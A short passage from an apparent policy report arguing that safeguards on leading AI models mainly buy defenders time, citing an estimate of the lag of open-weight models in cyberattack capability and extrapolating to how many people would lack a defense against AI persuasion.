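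Safeguards on the best models may therefore mainly give defenders time to prepare. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyberattacks, down from six to ten months. Nobody has established that the gap is the same for persuasion. If it is, and people adopted a new defense as quickly as organizations install patches in Lohn and Jackson's model, 23 to 43 percent of people would still lack the defense when open models caught up, even if it had been ready on the first day.
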